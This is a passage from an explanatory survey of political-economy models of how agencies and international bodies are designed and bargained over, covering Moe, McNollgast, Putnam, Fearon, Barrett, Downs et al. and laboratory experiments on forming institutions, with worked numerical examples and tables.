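constrained: 4(1 − p) − p = 4 − 5p

The constrained agency is better for its creators when p is above 0.4, because 4 − 5p is then greater than 10 − 20p.

| Chance of losing power | Flexible agency | Constrained agency | Makers' best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 3 | Flexible |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 0.6 | −2 | 1 | Constrained |
| 0.9 | −8 | −0.5 | No agency |

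Constraint lowers the agency's value to its makers by 6 when they govern and raises it by 9 when their opponents do, so the makers prefer constraint if the probability that their opponents govern is above 6/(6 + 9), or 0.4. If opponents could do less harm with a flexible agency, so that its value to the makers was −4 instead of −10, constraint would raise that value by only 3 and the threshold would rise to 6/(6 + 3), or about 0.67.

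When the chance that an agency's creators will lose power is between 0.5 and 0.8, they prefer a constrained agency to none, but no agency to a flexible one. A stronger design may therefore never have been an option, so a weak design doesn't prove that somebody sabotaged a stronger one.

The constraints help only if the next government can't easily repeal them. In Moe's account, America's many veto players make repeal difficult. Moe and Michael Caldwell argued in 1994 that legislated constraints offer little protection in a parliamentary system, where a new majority can rewrite the statute.

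### When rivals leave each other's agencies alone

de Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, turned Moe's argument into a formal model and got some different answers. In his game, chance decides which of two groups governs in each period. The governing group puts its own programme in place and decides whether to scrap its rival's. A group gets 1 if only its own programme is running, 0 if only the rival's is, and β if both are. If either group ever scraps the other's programme, both do so from then on whenever they govern.

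Neither group gains by breaking the truce if

β ≥ 1 − δq

where δ is the weight they put on the next period compared with this one and q is the chance that the stronger group is out of office in any given period. If δ is 0.9 and the groups are evenly matched, q is 0.5 and sharing has to be worth at least 0.55 to each. If the stronger group is out of office only one period in five, sharing has to be worth 0.82, because that group has little retaliation to fear. A truce is therefore easiest to sustain when elections are close, although Moe's argument suggests that this is when groups should be most afraid of each other.

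The groups in this game still care what happens to their programmes when they are out of power, so their rivals can punish them. Acemoglu's model seems to give the opposite result, with a ruler who is likely to lose office breaking his promises, because that ruler gets nothing after he leaves.

De Figueiredo then lets each group protect its programme permanently by giving up part of the programme's value. Both groups do so if they must give up little, and neither does if they must give up a great deal. In between, only the weaker group, the one that seldom governs, protects its programme. Weak groups will therefore create the clumsiest agencies, and the poor results may seem to justify keeping them out of power. Moe's main examples of political uncertainty were the environmental and consumer product safety agencies, whose supporters had long been shut out of power, so he may have mistaken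 the behaviour of weak groups for a general rule.

Part of the dispute is over what "uncertainty" means. De Figueiredo measures it by how evenly matched the groups are. He grants that his results support Moe's intuition if it means a group's own chance of losing, as in the 0.4 example.

### Procedures as a way to keep control

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast have a less gloomy explanation for these procedures. Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast* quotes their 1987 hypothesis that much of administrative law exists to help "elected politicians retain control of policymaking". An agency knows more than the legislators who created it, and it moves first, which gives it the freedom that Tsebelis expected where there are many veto players. If the House, the Senate and the president want different things, the agency can move policy anywhere between the two furthest apart, and at least one of them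 will block a reversal. The coalition that passes the law therefore has to build in its controls before the agency acts.

Procedures can help politicians control an agency without much effort. An agency that must announce its plans and take comments cannot surprise Congress with a finished policy. It learns which groups object, and the delay gives legislators time to intervene. The affected groups monitor the agency, an arrangement that Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared in 1984 to a fire alarm. They contrasted it with a police patrol, in which legislators look for problems themselves.

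As an invented example, suppose the law requires a strictness of 7 out of 10, but the agency's staff would prefer 3. A consumer group loses $1 million for each step below 7, and a challenge that would restore the original policy costs it $2 million. The agency can lower strictness to 5 before a challenge is worthwhile. If the agency judges this limit correctly, nobody brings a challenge, and an outsider who sees no oversight happening could wrongly conclude that there is none.

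The coalition can also "stack the deck" by choosing procedures that favour its own side. Heavy demands for evidence favour groups that can afford lawyers and experts, while public funding helps poorer groups take part. This is a serious problem for a body meant to serve the general public, because ten million people with $20 each at stake are unlikely to have anyone watching on their behalf, so most complaints will come from the ten firms on the other side.

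### Where the two accounts disagree

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argue that the winners of a political fight design an agency's structure to hold it to their deal. In Moe's theory, the losers also help design the agency, and they push for a structure that works badly. Moe also thinks the winners use procedures to stop elected officials from controlling the agency, whereas McCubbins, Noll and Weingast think procedures help those officials keep control.

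Moe returned to the argument in *Power and Political Institutions* (2005), where he accepts that an agency rests on a voluntary deal between the legislators, groups and bureaucrats inside the coalition. But the agency also binds everyone outside the coalition, who never agreed to the deal and cannot walk away. Moe stresses that winners can impose whatever they like, which is slightly at odds with his earlier claim that they usually have to compromise. How much they must compromise probably depends on how many opponents' votes they need, since a coalition that can pass its bill alone has no reason to let anyone cripple the agency.

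McNollgast (1999), in *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act*, come much closer to Moe. They assume that an agency's cost of making a decision is

K(P) + f(d, P)

where P is the burden of procedure and d is the distance between the decision and the original deal. K is a cost of every decision, including the faithful ones, and f grows as the agency strays. Moe's pessimism is mostly about K, and the case for procedure as a means of control rests on f. A requirement that raises K a lot and f very little makes an agency slow without making it any more obedient.

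The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 set common procedures for American federal agencies. Conservatives had pushed a stricter bill through Congress in 1940, but President Roosevelt vetoed it. The milder 1946 act passed Congress by voice vote. McNollgast argue that the New Deal Democrats changed their minds because they expected to lose the presidency in 1948, and slow procedures would make it hard for Republican appointees to undo their programmes. The Democrats had also stopped fearing the courts. Judges had issued more than 1,600 injunctions against New Deal laws in Roosevelt's first two years or so, but by 1946 he had appointed eight of the nine Supreme Court justices.

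This is a real case of the 0.4 example, although the timing also fits the view of many legal scholars that the act passed quietly because it mostly wrote down what courts already required. McNollgast also have to explain why conservatives voted for procedures that would constrain a Republican president. They argue that the act gave all members of Congress more power over the executive and gave conservatives some of the protections for individuals that they had wanted. Truman won in 1948, so Democrats did not need the insurance as soon as they had feared. By McNollgast's account, it proved useful in the 1980s, when courts resisted attempts by Reagan's appointees to roll back regulations.

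Tests of the two theories have given little support to the idea of control through procedure. Balla (1998), in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, studied a reform of the fees that Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, pays to doctors. If the comment process had favoured the reform's intended beneficiaries, the agency should have been most responsive to them, but it was more responsive to the doctors who expected their fees to be cut. Balla adds that Congress may still have influenced the agency in other ways.

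Woods surveyed American state administrators and found that where agencies had to carry out analyses such as cost-benefit tests, administrators thought elected officials had less influence over agency rules. This fits Moe's account better, though the finding is a correlation and relies on administrators' perceptions of influence.

Better evidence is scarce. Berry and Gersen explain in *Agency Design and Political Control* that an agency's form seldom changes, so studying one agency cannot show what effect its form has. Comparing agencies is also hard because they make different kinds of decisions, such as clean-air rules and merger rulings. Berry and Gersen got around this by comparing how agencies distribute federal money among congressional districts. They found that the share of political appointees in an agency's upper ranks affected how closely its spending followed politics. This supports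 Moe's view that people who want to protect an agency should limit the number of appointees, at least where the agency hands out money.

### Agencies that outgrow their design

Both theories treat the founding law as the main influence on an agency. Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) gives a reason to doubt that the law determines so much. Carpenter examines why the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture came to make their own policy between 1862 and 1928. According to the policy journal American Affairs, Carpenter defines bureaucratic autonomy as an agency's ability to pursue its agenda even against opposition from politicians and organised interests.

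Legal Planet's *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron* (2012) summarises Carpenter's finding that innovations such as parcel post, the Food and Drug Act and the agricultural extension service, which brought research to farmers, came from mid-level bureau chiefs, who often succeeded although Congress was indifferent or opposed. The chiefs used their reputations for competence and public spirit to win allies among groups as different as farmers, academics and businesses. A politician who attacked such a bureau would have had to justify the attack to these allies. According to American Affairs, agencies of this kind recruited unusually able people, published technical journals and worked through local offices, so the public could see what they did.

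If Carpenter is right, an agency can overcome a weak design, but some weaknesses are much harder to overcome than others. An agency can build a reputation while it fights lawsuits and holds tedious hearings, but not if it has no money or expires after three years. Sponsors who have to give something up should therefore be more reluctant to concede on funding and duration than on procedure.

It is less clear how far these cases apply to a modern regulator. The Post Office delivered to people's doors and the extension service helped farmers grow more, so both had grateful customers. A safety regulator's successes are mostly accidents that don't happen, and it often annoys the firms that see its work up close. Whether autonomy is good also depends on the agency's agenda. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast would describe a bureau that pursues its own agenda against the wishes of Congress as out of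 control.

### Concessions that buy acceptance

Moe describes opponents as "dedicated to crippling" an agency, but this is true of only some of them. A company that asks for a hearing and a right of appeal may just be afraid that the agency will ruin it by mistake. Gersen cites the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw's argument that procedures also serve fairness, transparency and legitimacy. Although McNollgast are interested in strategy, they agree that procedures with a principled justification are more likely to survive in the courts and in later sessions of Congress than those that serve only political ends.

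The best argument for accepting a weaker agency is that it may last longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong agency does 10 units of good a year, but its enemies have a 30 per cent chance of abolishing it each year. On average it will do 10/0.3, or about 33 units, over its lifetime. If concessions reduce its work to 4 units a year but cut the yearly risk to 5 per cent, it will do 4/0.05, or 80 units. If they reduce its work to 1 unit a year for the same cut in risk, it will do only 20, and the sponsors would do better with the strong version.

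The calculation assumes that concessions lower the risk, which they may not. Opponents who have secured a weak agency can later push to weaken it further, and an agency that achieves very little has few defenders. Moe expects opponents to keep looking for chances to impose new restrictions after the agency is founded.

Moe's work suggests that it is hard to strengthen an agency after creating it, which is what sponsors often hope to do. The vetoes that protect an agency from repeal also let its opponents block an amendment that would repair it, so a flaw the sponsors accepted to win the last few votes may last as long as the agency does.

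## Models of bargaining between states over international bodies

A treaty binds only the states that choose to join it, and no higher authority can make them keep their promises. An international body therefore has to be worth joining for each member, and stay worth obeying and paying for. By contrast, the statute that creates a national agency binds everyone in the country, including the people who opposed it, and the courts will enforce it.

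### Terms that have to pass at home

A signed treaty normally binds a state only after ratification, the domestic approval that many constitutions require from a legislature. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described such negotiations as a two-level game. A negotiator bargains with foreign governments at one table and with legislators, ministries and interest groups at another, and needs terms that are acceptable at both. Putnam also counts informal approval as ratification, so an austerity plan that a debtor government agrees with the International Monetary Fund fails ratification if the country's unions refuse to cooperate.

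A state's "win-set" is the set of all agreements that would gain the necessary support at home in a yes-or-no vote. Legislators cannot amend the text without reopening the talks, so they have to choose between that text and no agreement. Two states can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

Suppose two states are negotiating how strong to make an international inspectorate, on a scale from 0 to 10. State A wants a strong one, and its legislature would ratify any strength of 4 or more. State B wants a weak one, and the strongest inspectorate it will accept depends on its voting rule.

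| Approval needed in B | B would ratify | Both would ratify |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 0 to 7 | 4 to 7 |
| Two-thirds | 0 to 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Unanimity | 0 to 3 | Nothing |

The two-thirds rule helps B's negotiator, who can truthfully say that anything above 5 would fail at home. Unanimity makes B's position so rigid that there is no deal. American negotiators use their own country's two-thirds rule in this way. During the talks on the Panama Canal, the Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. The other side cannot easily check such warnings, and one British diplomat called complaints about domestic constraints "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation".

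An interest group that can influence 34 senators therefore has a say in the design of an international body without attending the talks. If shipowners can block ratification, for example, foreign governments may have to choose between a body that exempts shipping and no body at all. Putnam expects the hardest bargaining from large, self-sufficient countries, because most of their citizens lose little if the talks fail.

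A small win-set also makes a state a less reliable partner. Putnam distinguishes a government that breaks its word because it gains by doing so from one that cannot deliver because its legislature refuses, which he calls "involuntary defection". In the 1960s American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule known as the American Selling Price, but Congress would not ratify the change. To make American promises more credible to foreign governments, a 1974 trade law guaranteed an up-or-down vote on future deals. In return, to satisfy Congress, the law gave private industry a formal role in the talks through committees that could advise the negotiators.

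Foreign negotiations can also help a government get past opponents at home. At the Bonn summit of 1978, Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of its national product, Japan promised to aim for 7 per cent growth, and President Carter promised to free domestic oil prices. A minority inside each government already wanted the promised measure but could not get it adopted. Chancellor Schmidt "let himself be pushed" into a stimulus he privately favoured, and American officials occasionally asked foreigners to press them harder on oil. The summit also made new trades possible. An opponent of higher oil prices might accept them in return for export jobs, which a purely domestic deal could not offer because they depended on faster growth abroad.

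Disagreement at home can make a treaty easier to reach. Suppose that 45 per cent of voters would accept only design A, 45 per cent would accept only design B, and 10 per cent would accept either. Each design would beat no agreement by 55 to 45, so the negotiator could accept whichever one the other state prefers. If 90 per cent would accept only A, the country would be more united, but its negotiator could offer only that design. The Bonn accord, however, was a set of policy promises and did not create a lasting body. A ministry that would lose authority to such a body may be much harder to compensate with export jobs.

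### Worth enforcing, so worth fighting over

Political scientists had long argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for many years, because a state that cheats can expect retaliation later. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, pointed out that states have to choose a deal before they can enforce it, and that a long future makes the choice harder.

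In Fearon's model, two states first bargain over two possible agreements. Both prefer either one to none, but they have different favourites. The bargaining is a war of attrition, like the one Alesina and Drazen used to explain delayed budget reforms. Both states hold out, though delay hurts them both, until one gives in. Once they have an agreement, each state can gain for a while by cheating, until the other notices and stops cooperating for good.

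If the bargaining does not end at once, the expected delay is

D / [r(1 + c₁ + c₂ − D)]

D is how much more a state gains from its preferred agreement than from the other one, on a scale where the best possible deal is worth 1 per year and the worst 0. The two states lose c₁ and c₂ per year without an agreement, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. In Fearon's numerical example, D is 1, c₁ and c₂ are both 5, and r is 10 per cent. The expected delay is then one year, and the chance of settling within the first year is about 63 per cent. If r is 2 per cent, because the states care more about the future or expect the agreement to last longer, the expected delay rises to five years and the chance of settling within the first year falls to about 18 per cent. These figures are for the slowest version of the model. In other versions, one state may concede immediately.

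A lower r also makes an agreement easier to enforce. An agreement holds as long as each state would detect cheating soon enough, and the longest tolerable delay in detection is also inversely proportional to r. If r halves, the agreement can survive even if inspectors take twice as long to catch cheating, but the states can expect to spend twice as long arguing over its terms.

Central banks that want to prop up a currency for a few months should therefore agree faster than governments founding a permanent organisation. A fixed term or a scheduled renegotiation could shorten the talks, because a state that accepts bad terms would not be stuck with them forever. But, as with domestic agencies, an expiry date gives opponents a chance to end the body by doing nothing.

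The result depends on states having only two agreements to choose from. If states can offer any compromise and know each other's position, they settle at once in the standard models. Delay can return when a state does not know how badly the other needs a deal, because the other can then hold out for a long time to prove that it does not need one urgently. Fearon concedes that theory gives no clear answer for this more realistic case.

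Fearon finds support in histories of trade, finance and arms talks, where the main obstacle was usually disagreement over who would make concessions rather than fear of cheating. Fearon also notes that this evidence is biased, because states that expect the other side to cheat are unlikely to start serious talks, so historians of negotiations will seldom come across them.

### Power over the terms of membership

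In Fearon's model, the state that loses less from having no agreement tends to hold out longer and get its way. Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, had already argued that power of this kind explains a good deal about which international rules exist. He argued that in global communications, states mostly disagreed over which point to choose on the "Pareto frontier", the set of arrangements in which no state can gain without another losing. He was objecting to the common view that cooperation fails mainly because states lack information or cannot trust each other.

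Suppose one technical standard would give state A 10 and state B 6, a second would give A 6 and B 10, and having no common standard would give each 3. Both standards are efficient. The two states disagree about who should get the extra 4, so neither better monitoring nor a neutral expert would help them choose between the standards.

Krasner found that states had established international rules for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, but not for broadcasting or for observing other countries from satellites. A plausible reason is that two states transmitting on the same frequency can ruin each other's signals, so even the stronger one needs an agreement. A state with a satellite, however, can photograph its neighbours without their help.

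In *Ruling the World*, Gruber (2000) argues that states may join a body voluntarily and still end up worse off than before it existed. Suppose three states each get 10 from the present arrangement. Two of them create a trade body that raises their own payoffs to 14 and draws business away from the third, whose payoff drops to 4. The third state would get 7 by joining, so it joins, even though it is worse off than it was at 10. Gruber calls the founders' advantage "go-it-alone power" because they would gain from the body even if the third state stayed out.

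The third state can refuse to join, but it cannot get its 10 back, so it is not a veto player in Tsebelis's sense. Sponsors can therefore avoid compensating every state for its consent. They can start with the willing states and let the others find that staying out now hurts them. The reluctant members may then try to undermine the body from within. In *Rethinking the Rational Foundations of Supranational Governance*, a related article on the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), Gruber (1999) argues that founders design institutions partly to prevent such sabotage if opponents later gain power. The agencies Moe describes had similar protections, which may make an international body just as clumsy.

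Gruber's main cases are NAFTA and European monetary union. In the review *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance praised Gruber's account of why states join but rejected his explanation for the growing number and strength of international institutions. The claim that some members lost is also hard to test, because it depends on how they would have fared if nobody had founded the body. A government that says it had no choice may be making excuses to voters.

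### A treaty among a hundred states

Go-it-alone power works when states are worse off for being left out. On problems such as climate change, outsiders benefit from whatever the members do, so states have an incentive to stay out. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, worked out how many states would join a treaty on such a problem.

Suppose 100 identical states can each contribute or not. Contributing costs a state 2.5 and yields 1 to every state, including the contributor. A state that contributes alone loses 1.5. If all 100 contribute, each gets 97.5 (100 − 2.5), for a total of 9,750.

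Barrett assumes that states freely decide whether to join a treaty, that members then choose what is best for them as a group, and that they always keep their word. Two members would each get 2 − 2.5, or −0.5, by contributing, so they would agree not to. Three members would each get 0.5, so they would contribute. The next step is to check whether any member would want to leave.

| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets |
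|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 100 | 97.5 | 99 |

If one of three members leaves, the other two stop contributing and the leaver loses its 0.5. If one of four leaves, the other three keep contributing, so the leaver saves the 2.5 cost of its contribution and loses only the benefit of 1 it got from it. The treaty therefore shrinks until it has three members. In general, the number of members is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of a contribution divided by its benefit to each state, a ratio of 2.5 in this case. The three members get 0.5 each and the 97 outsiders get 3 each, for a total of 292.5, or 3 per cent of what full cooperation would bring.

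The 100 states could agree that if anyone leaves, everyone stops contributing. A state that left would then fall from 97.5 to 0, so nobody would leave if they believed the threat. But once a state had left, the other 99 would each get 96.5 if they kept contributing and nothing if they stopped, so they would renegotiate and drop the threat. In Acemoglu's model, citizens could keep a ruler honest by hiding for good after one betrayal. Barrett objects that governments can always renegotiate, so the only believable punishments are those that the punishers would still want to carry out after a state had left. In a version of the model where states meet repeatedly and might cheat, the limit is still three.

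Oddly, this means treaties attract the most members when they achieve the least. In the table, the benefit stays at 1 per state and only the cost of contributing changes.

| Cost | States that contribute | Total gain | Total gain if all contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 292.5 | 9,750 |
| 49.5 | 50 | 2,525 | 5,050 |
| 99.5 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

When a state gains only slightly more from everyone's contributions combined than it gives up by contributing, the treaty needs every member, and no state benefits from leaving. But the treaty then makes each state only slightly better off. A large number of signatories is therefore weak evidence that a treaty does much good.

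The model does not account for differences in states' size or in how much they contribute. Some bodies can also keep their benefits from outsiders, which is why Barrett says the model does not suit trade agreements. With only two states, full cooperation is always possible, so a deal between two dominant powers, such as one between the United States and China on AI, may not face the problem the model describes.

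Domestic politics can also lead more states to join a treaty. *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties* (Harstad and Kessler, 2024) models governments that want sustainable policies in future but are tempted to spend while in office. More states sign than in the traditional model, especially where politics is unstable and polarised, because a government can use the treaty to bind later governments, including its own future self. This resembles Moe's argument about political uncertainty.

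### Getting past three members

A minimum-participation clause delays a treaty until a set number of states have ratified it. If Barrett's 100 states set the number at 100, each gets 97.5 by ratifying and nothing by refusing, so they all ratify. But if one refuses, the other 99 have good reason to lower the threshold and go ahead without it, so a state that expects this will hold out. Olson had a similar worry about pledges that bind nobody until everyone signs. Barrett observes that most treaties end up with more members than their clause requires, which suggests that the clause often helps states coordinate rather than forcing them to join. Some treaties also set a minimum membership for staying in force. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), describes a plant protection agreement among 22 countries that ends automatically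 if too few of them remain.

Trade restrictions on outsiders can do more. A state in the example saves only 1.5 by staying out, so any penalty above 1.5 would bring it in. Suppose each member's restrictions impose a penalty of 0.05 on an outsider. Three members can then impose only 0.15, too little to bring any state in. Thirty-one can impose 1.55, so once the treaty has that many members, every outsider does better by joining. With a minimum-participation clause set at 40, no state would have to contribute until the treaty was large enough for the penalties to work. However, restrictions also reduce the members' own trade, and if that loss is too large, outsiders will not expect members to keep the restrictions in place.

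Among identical states, side payments require payers who can commit to keep paying. An outsider loses 1.5 by contributing, while each of the three members gains 1, so each member could pay the outsider 0.5 and still come out ahead. If they paid all 97 outsiders, each member would end up with 49. But if one member then left, the other two would still gain by paying the outsiders, and the one that left would get 99 without contributing or paying.

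International agreements are more promising when states differ. A rich country that gains enough from its own action will act whatever the others do, and it may also be willing to pay poorer countries to join. Barrett thinks industrial countries were in this position on the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

### Shallow agreements and whether they deepen

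Barrett's treaty stays small even though its members never cheat, so high compliance does not show that states are cooperating much. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made a similar point in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, against what they called the "managerial" school. Abram Chayes, Antonia Handler Chayes and others in this school had found that states usually keep their treaties with little enforcement. They attributed most violations to vague wording, lack of administrative capacity or unexpected social and economic changes, and recommended technical help and consultation instead of punishment.

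Downs and his co-authors replied that states mostly sign treaties they would find easy to keep. They compared this to school orchestras that rehearse 75 per cent less and still make about as few mistakes as those in a rival district, because they have switched to easier pieces. They defined an agreement's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would do without it. In their model of two countries that would otherwise both charge 100 per cent tariffs, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from keeping the deal. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

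Arms control provides some support for the theory of Downs and colleagues. SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent, in line with what both sides were planning anyway. Later treaties made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement, which Downs and colleagues attribute to the collapse of the Soviet system. They may be right, but this explanation makes their theory harder to refute. Their measure of depth is also hard to test, since nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty.

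The best reply is that a shallow body may be a first step. States have less to fight over when they set it up, so by Fearon's logic they should agree on it sooner. Once it exists, its members can learn what the others are doing and add obligations later. World trade rules followed roughly this path, and European integration deepened too. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, either party to a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. The World Trade Organization, which replaced it in 1995, made rulings and retaliation automatic unless every member objected.

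Downs and colleagues accept both examples but point out that enforcement grew along with the obligations. They argue that the trade deal would not have been possible without it. The timing does not show whether they are right, because governments that had come to want freer trade for other reasons would also have been more willing to accept penalties. Downs and colleagues themselves say that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

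Some shallow agreements never deepened. For example, states around the Mediterranean agreed on a plan with no meaningful limits on dumping, and pollution got worse. Rules against oil discharges from tankers achieved little between 1954 and 1978, but states then required tankers to carry special ballast tanks, which inspectors could easily check, and allowed ports to detain ships that lacked the right certificate. A day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect.

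Governments may prefer weak penalties because they expect to need an escape themselves. In a recession, an industry may offer political leaders more in return for protection than they would lose from voters, and a leader who foresees this will not agree to severe punishment for giving in. One answer is to begin with a few states that are unlikely to need the escape, hold them to strict rules, and admit others later. The alternative is to admit everyone on easy terms and tighten the rules afterwards, but if amendments require unanimity, every member can veto the stricter rules.

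## Laboratory experiments and surveys on voting for new institutions

In a laboratory experiment, volunteers play a game based on one of the models, and the experimenter pays them according to how they do. Because the experimenter sets the payoffs, he or she knows whether a reform would leave the players better off. This makes it harder for a sceptic to argue that a blocked reform had drawbacks its supporters left out, which is always possible with reforms outside the laboratory.

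### Deals with and without binding promises

Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014), in *The Political Coase Theorem*, tested whether people reach efficient deals when they can bind themselves to keep them. They varied how much the players could commit and measured the players' combined earnings. Players earned more together when they could commit more, as Acemoglu's argument predicts. This held even when only one side could commit, and even when players first had to hand over some political power in order to commit.

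The model's predictions were less accurate at the extremes. When players could hardly commit, they cooperated more than predicted, so some must have kept or trusted promises that nothing enforced. When they could commit almost fully, they cooperated less than predicted. Only large improvements in players' ability to commit made a significant difference to cooperation. This gives a sponsor trying to reassure a suspicious industry reason to doubt that a slightly firmer promise will help much. Money paid in advance, or an exemption written into the statute, is a stronger commitment.

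Trust between politicians may substitute for binding promises, but it can also cause a reform to fail. Fischbacher and Schudy (2010) argue that legislators who trust each other may reject a comprehensive package because they expect to trade votes on parts of it afterwards. Suppose three legislators each have a favourite bill that would give their own district 6 and cost the other two districts 2 each. If all three bills pass as a package, every district gains 2. But if two of the legislators vote only for each other's bills, their districts gain 4 each and the third loses 4. Those two legislators prefer this outcome to the package, even though the total gain falls from 6 to 4.

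Whoever votes second in such a trade could accept the first vote and not return the favour. Between strangers, the trade would probably collapse, and the package would look attractive again. Colleagues who trust each other to return favours expect the trade to hold, so they vote the package down. Trust therefore blocks the package here, whereas the models of blocked reform mostly treat a lack of trust as the obstacle.

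### Voting without knowing who will gain

In the example with 100 voters, a reform that would have benefited 51 of them failed because only 49 knew they would gain. Cason and Mui (2003) tested this argument, which comes from Fernandez and Rodrik, in *Testing Political Economy Models of Reform in the Laboratory*. In a follow-up, *Uncertainty and Resistance to Reform in Laboratory Participation Games*, they made participation in the decision costly, which tempted each player to leave it to others on the same side.

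Cason and Mui found that uncertainty still made reform less common when participation was costly. This was not obvious in advance. In the 100-voter example, a sure winner gains 5 from the reform, while an uncertain voter expects to lose only about 0.76. If voting costs 1, no uncertain voter would vote against the reform, even if she were certain to decide the outcome. A sure winner might vote, and a handful of them would be enough to pass it, but each may stay at home in the hope that another will turn up.

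Players in these games know the odds, while a company facing a new regulator has to guess them, and its guess may be biased toward what its lobbyists want or what it fears. The experiments therefore support Fernandez and Rodrik's claim that uncertainty alone can block a good reform, but they can't show how often it does so outside the laboratory. They also do little to test Caplan's complaint that voters are economically illiterate, since players don't need to know any economics to read a table of payoffs.

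### Who joins a body that can punish its members

Barrett's model predicts that a treaty among identical states will shrink to the smallest group that gains by acting together. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) gave volunteers much the same choice. In each round, four players received 20 points each and could contribute any number of them to a common fund. Each point in the fund gave every player 0.4 points, so contributing a point produced 1.6 points for the group but only 0.4 for the contributor.

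Before contributing, each player said whether he or she would join an organisation whose members had to pay in all 20 points. The willing players learned how many others had volunteered and then voted on whether to go ahead. A single no vote stopped it. The organisation cost 2 points to run, which the members shared, and it had no power over outsiders. If outsiders contribute nothing, the payoffs are:

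| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 36 |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 |
| 4 | 31.5 | – |

Two members would earn less than they would with no organisation, so an organisation needs at least three. If players care only about their own points, the stable outcome is for three to join while the fourth stays out and earns 44 points. The three accept this because they each earn 23.3 points, more than the 20 they would earn without an organisation. In a second version of the game, each point in the fund returned 0.65 points to every player, so two members were enough.

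Kosfeld and colleagues ran the experiment at the University of Amsterdam with 164 people. The 0.4 and 0.65 versions each had 44 players, who stayed in the same groups of four for 20 rounds. The other 76 people played without the option of an organisation. In the 0.4 version, groups founded an organisation in 43 per cent of rounds, and 83 per cent of those organisations included all four players. In the 0.65 version, groups founded one in 60 per cent of rounds, and 68 per cent of those included all four players.

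The players mostly refused the outcome Barrett's logic predicts. When exactly three volunteered in the 0.4 version, they went ahead only 23 per cent of the time, although each of them would have gained 3.3 points. When all four volunteered, they went ahead 69 per cent of the time, rising to 94 per cent in the last five rounds. Those who offered to join put the chance of everyone joining at 65 per cent on average, and the chance of exactly three at only 22 per cent, so they had not simply misjudged how many others would volunteer.

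Kosfeld and colleagues put the refusals down to fairness. In a three-member organisation, the outsider gets about 20.7 points more than each member. Averaged over the three other players, that is a gap of 6.9. If a member puts a weight of α on this gap, the organisation is worth

23.3 − 6.9α

to her. She gets 20 without it, so she refuses if α is above about 0.48. In the 0.65 version members would give up much more by refusing, and it would take a dislike of inequality more than four times as strong. Players there did accept three-member organisations more often, though still only 37 per cent of the time.

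Fairness may not fully explain the refusals. Because the groups stayed together, three players who refused could hope that the fourth would join in the next round, and each of them would then earn 8.2 points more per round than in an organisation of three. Even a perfectly selfish player might bargain this hard. Refusing also cost little money. The average player earned €23.90 for about two hours, or a little over a euro per round, so turning down 3.3 points cost well under fifty cents. A government that turned down a treaty on these grounds could lose far more.

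Being able to form an organisation raised contributions a lot where cooperation was hardest. In the 0.4 version, contributions over all rounds averaged 10.6 points in groups with this option and 5.0 in groups without it. In the groups without it, contributions fell from 12.4 in the first round to 0.7 in the last. In the 0.65 version, the averages were 14.1 and 12.4, a difference that could be due to chance.

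Failing to agree may also have lowered contributions. In the 0.65 version, players who tried but failed to found an organisation contributed 8.5 points on average, compared with 12.4 among players who never had the option. This difference is only marginally significant, and the groups that did not agree may have been less cooperative to begin with.

Members could not cheat, because the rules bound them to pay in everything. The experiment is therefore about founding a body and has little to say about enforcing its rules, which Downs and his co-authors thought was the harder part of deep cooperation. (Kosfeld and colleagues also tried a version in which members could hold back and pay a penalty. Players learned more slowly, but otherwise the results did not differ significantly.)

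In the experiment, people often founded a body that included everyone, which should unravel according to Barrett's model of treaties. But they also rejected partial bodies that would have benefited all their members. Kosfeld and colleagues see a parallel in the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. When the United States withdrew in 2001, Australia's environment minister said he did not think the protocol would succeed without the Americans. Four players can plausibly hold out until all of them join, but if a hundred states each insisted on full membership, any one of them could stop the rest.

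### Overlooking how a rule changes other people

Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2018), in *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects*, found that voters can reject good reforms for a reason most of the models leave out. Voters in their experiment could see exactly how a new rule would change their payoffs, but they underestimated how much it would change other people's behavior.

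In an invented example, two firms can each run a clean factory or a dirty one. A proposed inspectorate would charge each firm a fee of 1 and fine a firm 5 for running a dirty factory.

| Your factory | Inspectorate? | Other firm is clean | Other firm is dirty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No | 10 | 2 |
| Dirty | No | 13 | 4 |
| Clean | Yes | 9 | 1 |
| Dirty | Yes | 7 | −2 |

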